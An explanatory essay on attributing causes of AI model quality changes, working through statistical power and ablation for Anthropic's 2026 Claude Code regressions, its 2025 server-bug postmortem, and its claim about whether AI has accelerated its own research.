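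But the effects of separate changes don't always add. Suppose an assistant scores 56% with neither of two new instructions, 56% with either one alone and 53% with both. Removing either instruction from the final version restores three points, so the two ablations together seem to explain a six-point fall, when the score fell by only three. Each instruction lowers the score only when the other is present, and there is no single correct way to divide the fall between them. Detecting such an interaction takes about four times as many attempts as detecting a single effect of the same size.

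The comparison also has to recreate the conditions in which the fault occurred. A company may no longer have the old server software, or may not be able to reproduce the length and variety of customers' sessions. In that case, an ablation may show no effect only because the test was too unlike real use.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, many users again complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes:

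- **Less thinking by default.** On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- **Lost reasoning.** On 26 March, it introduced a feature that deleted the assistant's earlier reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the deletions continued on every later turn in that session. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
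- **Shorter replies.** On 16 April, it added an instruction to write at most 25 words between actions and normally at most 100 in a final reply. It removed this on 20 April.

The first two changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the third also affected the new Opus 4.7. The first change did not affect users who had chosen their own effort setting, and the second did not affect people who never left a session idle. From 26 March to 7 April, some users had both problems, some had one and some had neither. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

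Suppose an outside tracker ran 50 newly drawn tasks a day, knew the baseline of 56% exactly and was affected by each change on every task. Without the overlap between the first two changes, it would have had this much data on each:

| Change | Days | Runs | Standard error | Fall detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less thinking by default | 34 | 1,700 | 1.2 points | 3.4 points |
| Lost reasoning | 15 | 750 | 1.8 points | 5.1 points |
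| Shorter replies | 4 | 200 | 3.5 points | 9.8 points |

Anthropic later measured a 3% drop in scores from the instruction to write shorter replies. If that means three percentage points, the drop was smaller than the standard error of 3.5 points, and the tracker would have had a 14% chance of detecting it. Repeating the same 50 tasks would have raised that chance to about 22%. Reliable detection would have taken about 2,150 runs on new tasks, or 43 days at 50 runs a day, but the instruction was in use for only four days. If Anthropic meant 3% of the original score, the drop would be 1.7 points on this tracker and would take about 6,800 runs to detect.

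Even if a tracker had detected a change that week, the cause would have been hard to find. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on the same day as the new instruction, so a tracker that always used the newest model would have measured their combined effect. A tracker that started a fresh session for each task would have missed the second change however many runs it did, because the bug appeared only after an hour of inactivity.

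Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks before release, and its usual evaluations showed no decline. During the investigation, it removed lines from the assistant's instructions one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. An experiment like this can detect a drop that the daily history misses because the company chooses how many runs to make. Even after the four days were over, it could collect 2,300 attempts with the instruction and 2,300 without it.

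Anthropic published the result without naming the evaluation or giving the number of runs or a confidence interval. Searching through many evaluations also adds false alarms. With 20 independent evaluations and a 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models did worse on the same evaluation. If both falls were significant, the probability that unchanged models would produce such a pair on any of 20 evaluations is about 1%. Removing the instruction also took little effort, so Anthropic had good reason to do it on moderate evidence.

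Anthropic says that the instruction harmed coding quality in combination with other changes to the assistant's instructions, so the 3% may not apply to a version with different accompanying changes. The company plans to test every change to the instructions on a broad set of evaluations for each model, and to continue removing individual lines to measure their effects.

The bug that deleted reasoning was harder to reproduce. Anthropic's staff were using a version with an unrelated experiment in how messages queue. A separate change to how the program displays reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as customers.

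The symptoms support this explanation. An assistant that loses its earlier reasoning should become forgetful, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools, as users reported. Deleting the reasoning also stopped the servers from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. The bug therefore accounts for both kinds of complaint, which a general loss of ability would not obviously connect. Developers who used the models directly, without Claude Code or related products, were unaffected, which suggests that the problem was in the software around the models.

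The evidence that these three changes explain all the complaints is weaker. Anthropic did not publish counts of complaints before and after each fix, and the ablation measured one instruction's effect on an evaluation, not on users' satisfaction. As Hasselmann's warning implies, a fourth cause that the company didn't list could also have contributed.

### When users noticed before the evaluations did

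Eight months earlier, Anthropic's evaluations had missed faults that users were reporting. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the servers that run its models.

The first bug began on 5 August 2025, when the system started sending some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long texts. It initially affected about 0.8% of requests to that model, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. The second bug began on 25 August and occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English questions. The third, introduced at about the same time, sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

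A small share of bad requests barely changes an average score. If 0.8% of an assistant's test runs went to the wrong servers and all of them failed, a success rate of 56% would fall by only 0.45 points. Detecting that drop would take about 96,000 runs, even if the baseline were known exactly. The real effect was probably smaller, because a request to the wrong server could still succeed. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

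Users can still notice such a fault because they send many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of at least one bad reply. In practice, after one request went to the wrong server, the user's later requests were likely to go there too, so a minority of users had a much worse experience than the average suggests. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of the Claude Code users active during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

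Anthropic could not immediately identify the cause from the complaints. In early August, it could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, it did not connect them with that day's change in traffic, which seemed routine. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Symptoms differed between models and platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause.

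Those differences helped Anthropic trace the causes once it knew what to look for. The wrong characters appeared only on the company's own service, which suggested that the fault was in its own servers. The traffic error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's. A platform that runs the same model without the suspected fault is a natural control. Climate scientists similarly compare regions or periods that they expect a cause to affect differently.

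The third bug shows why a list of recent changes may be misleading. In December 2024, Anthropic added a temporary fix for a related problem. It removed the fix on 26 August 2025 because it believed it had solved the underlying problem. The removal exposed an older fault in a program that prepares the model's calculations for Google's chips. The bad replies required both the older fault and the removal of the fix, so neither alone was the cause. The fault also came and went depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

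Anthropic confirmed the third bug in Haiku 3.5 and found user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. Reversing the change was sensible for all three models, although the evidence that it had caused a problem ranged from confirmed to possible.

Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It developed tests that better distinguish working software from faulty software, and planned to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. A test on a separate, correctly configured server can't detect a fault in how live traffic reaches the servers, however many runs it includes. In 2026, as in 2025, Anthropic began investigating after users reported problems. This time, it could reproduce the effect of the new instruction in a controlled comparison, using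 an evaluation sensitive enough to show it.

### Has AI sped up AI research?

Anthropic makes a harder claim about causes in its 2026 system cards, its reports on new models' abilities and risks. It finds no sustained doubling in the pace of its research that is attributable to AI. Its evidence includes the trend in its models' capabilities, measured on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If AI had greatly accelerated the research, the trend should eventually have become steeper.

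A capability trend can show whether progress has sped up, but attribution requires another number:

effect of AI on the pace = actual pace / pace without AI

The denominator is how fast Anthropic would have progressed with the same staff, computing power and ideas from elsewhere, but without help from its models. Nobody has observed this. Three invented cases show how much depends on it:

| Actual pace, compared with a year earlier | Pace without AI | Effect of AI |
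|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 2 times | 2 times | None |
| Unchanged | 0.5 times | 2 times |

In the first two cases, the trend becomes at least twice as steep, but AI has not doubled the pace. More staff and computing power account for some or all of the acceleration. In the third, AI has doubled the pace, but the trend looks steady because the remaining problems have become twice as hard. Similarly, in climate science, Risser and colleagues estimate that cooling from industrial particles hid part of the warming from greenhouse gases.

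A steeper trend is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a doubling caused by AI. The trend may also lag behind the research, because an idea has to go through training and testing before it affects a released model's score. If that takes six months, an acceleration that began two months ago won't be visible yet. The word "sustained" in Anthropic's claim makes a false alarm from one unusually good model less likely, but also delays detection of a real acceleration.

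The company could estimate part of the missing counterfactual with an experiment. It could randomly assign research tasks to be done with or without AI and compare how long they take. But faster tasks do not speed up the whole of research by the same amount. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and the rest is unchanged, the overall speed rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If half the work becomes ten times as fast, the whole becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the pace would only double, because researchers would still have to do the other half and wait for experiments to finish. The formula also assumes people keep doing the same work. If AI lets them attempt projects they would otherwise have abandoned, the effect could be larger.

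Anthropic could capture such effects by withholding AI from an entire team for several months. That would be expensive, and the comparison would tend to understate the total effect because the team would still benefit from code, tools and ideas that colleagues had produced with AI. With only a few teams, luck and differences between their projects could also outweigh a real doubling.

Under the two-step approach of Hegerl and colleagues, Anthropic would first need to show how much AI speeds up individual tasks, and then how much that speeds up research as a whole. Experiments can provide good evidence for the first step, but the second depends largely on judgement about bottlenecks. Outsiders are in an even weaker position because they see only a redacted version of the evidence.

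The finding therefore supports the claim that Anthropic has not detected a sustained doubling caused by AI. To show that AI contributed less than a doubling, the company would need to estimate its pace without AI, with an interval narrow enough to exclude the third case in the table.
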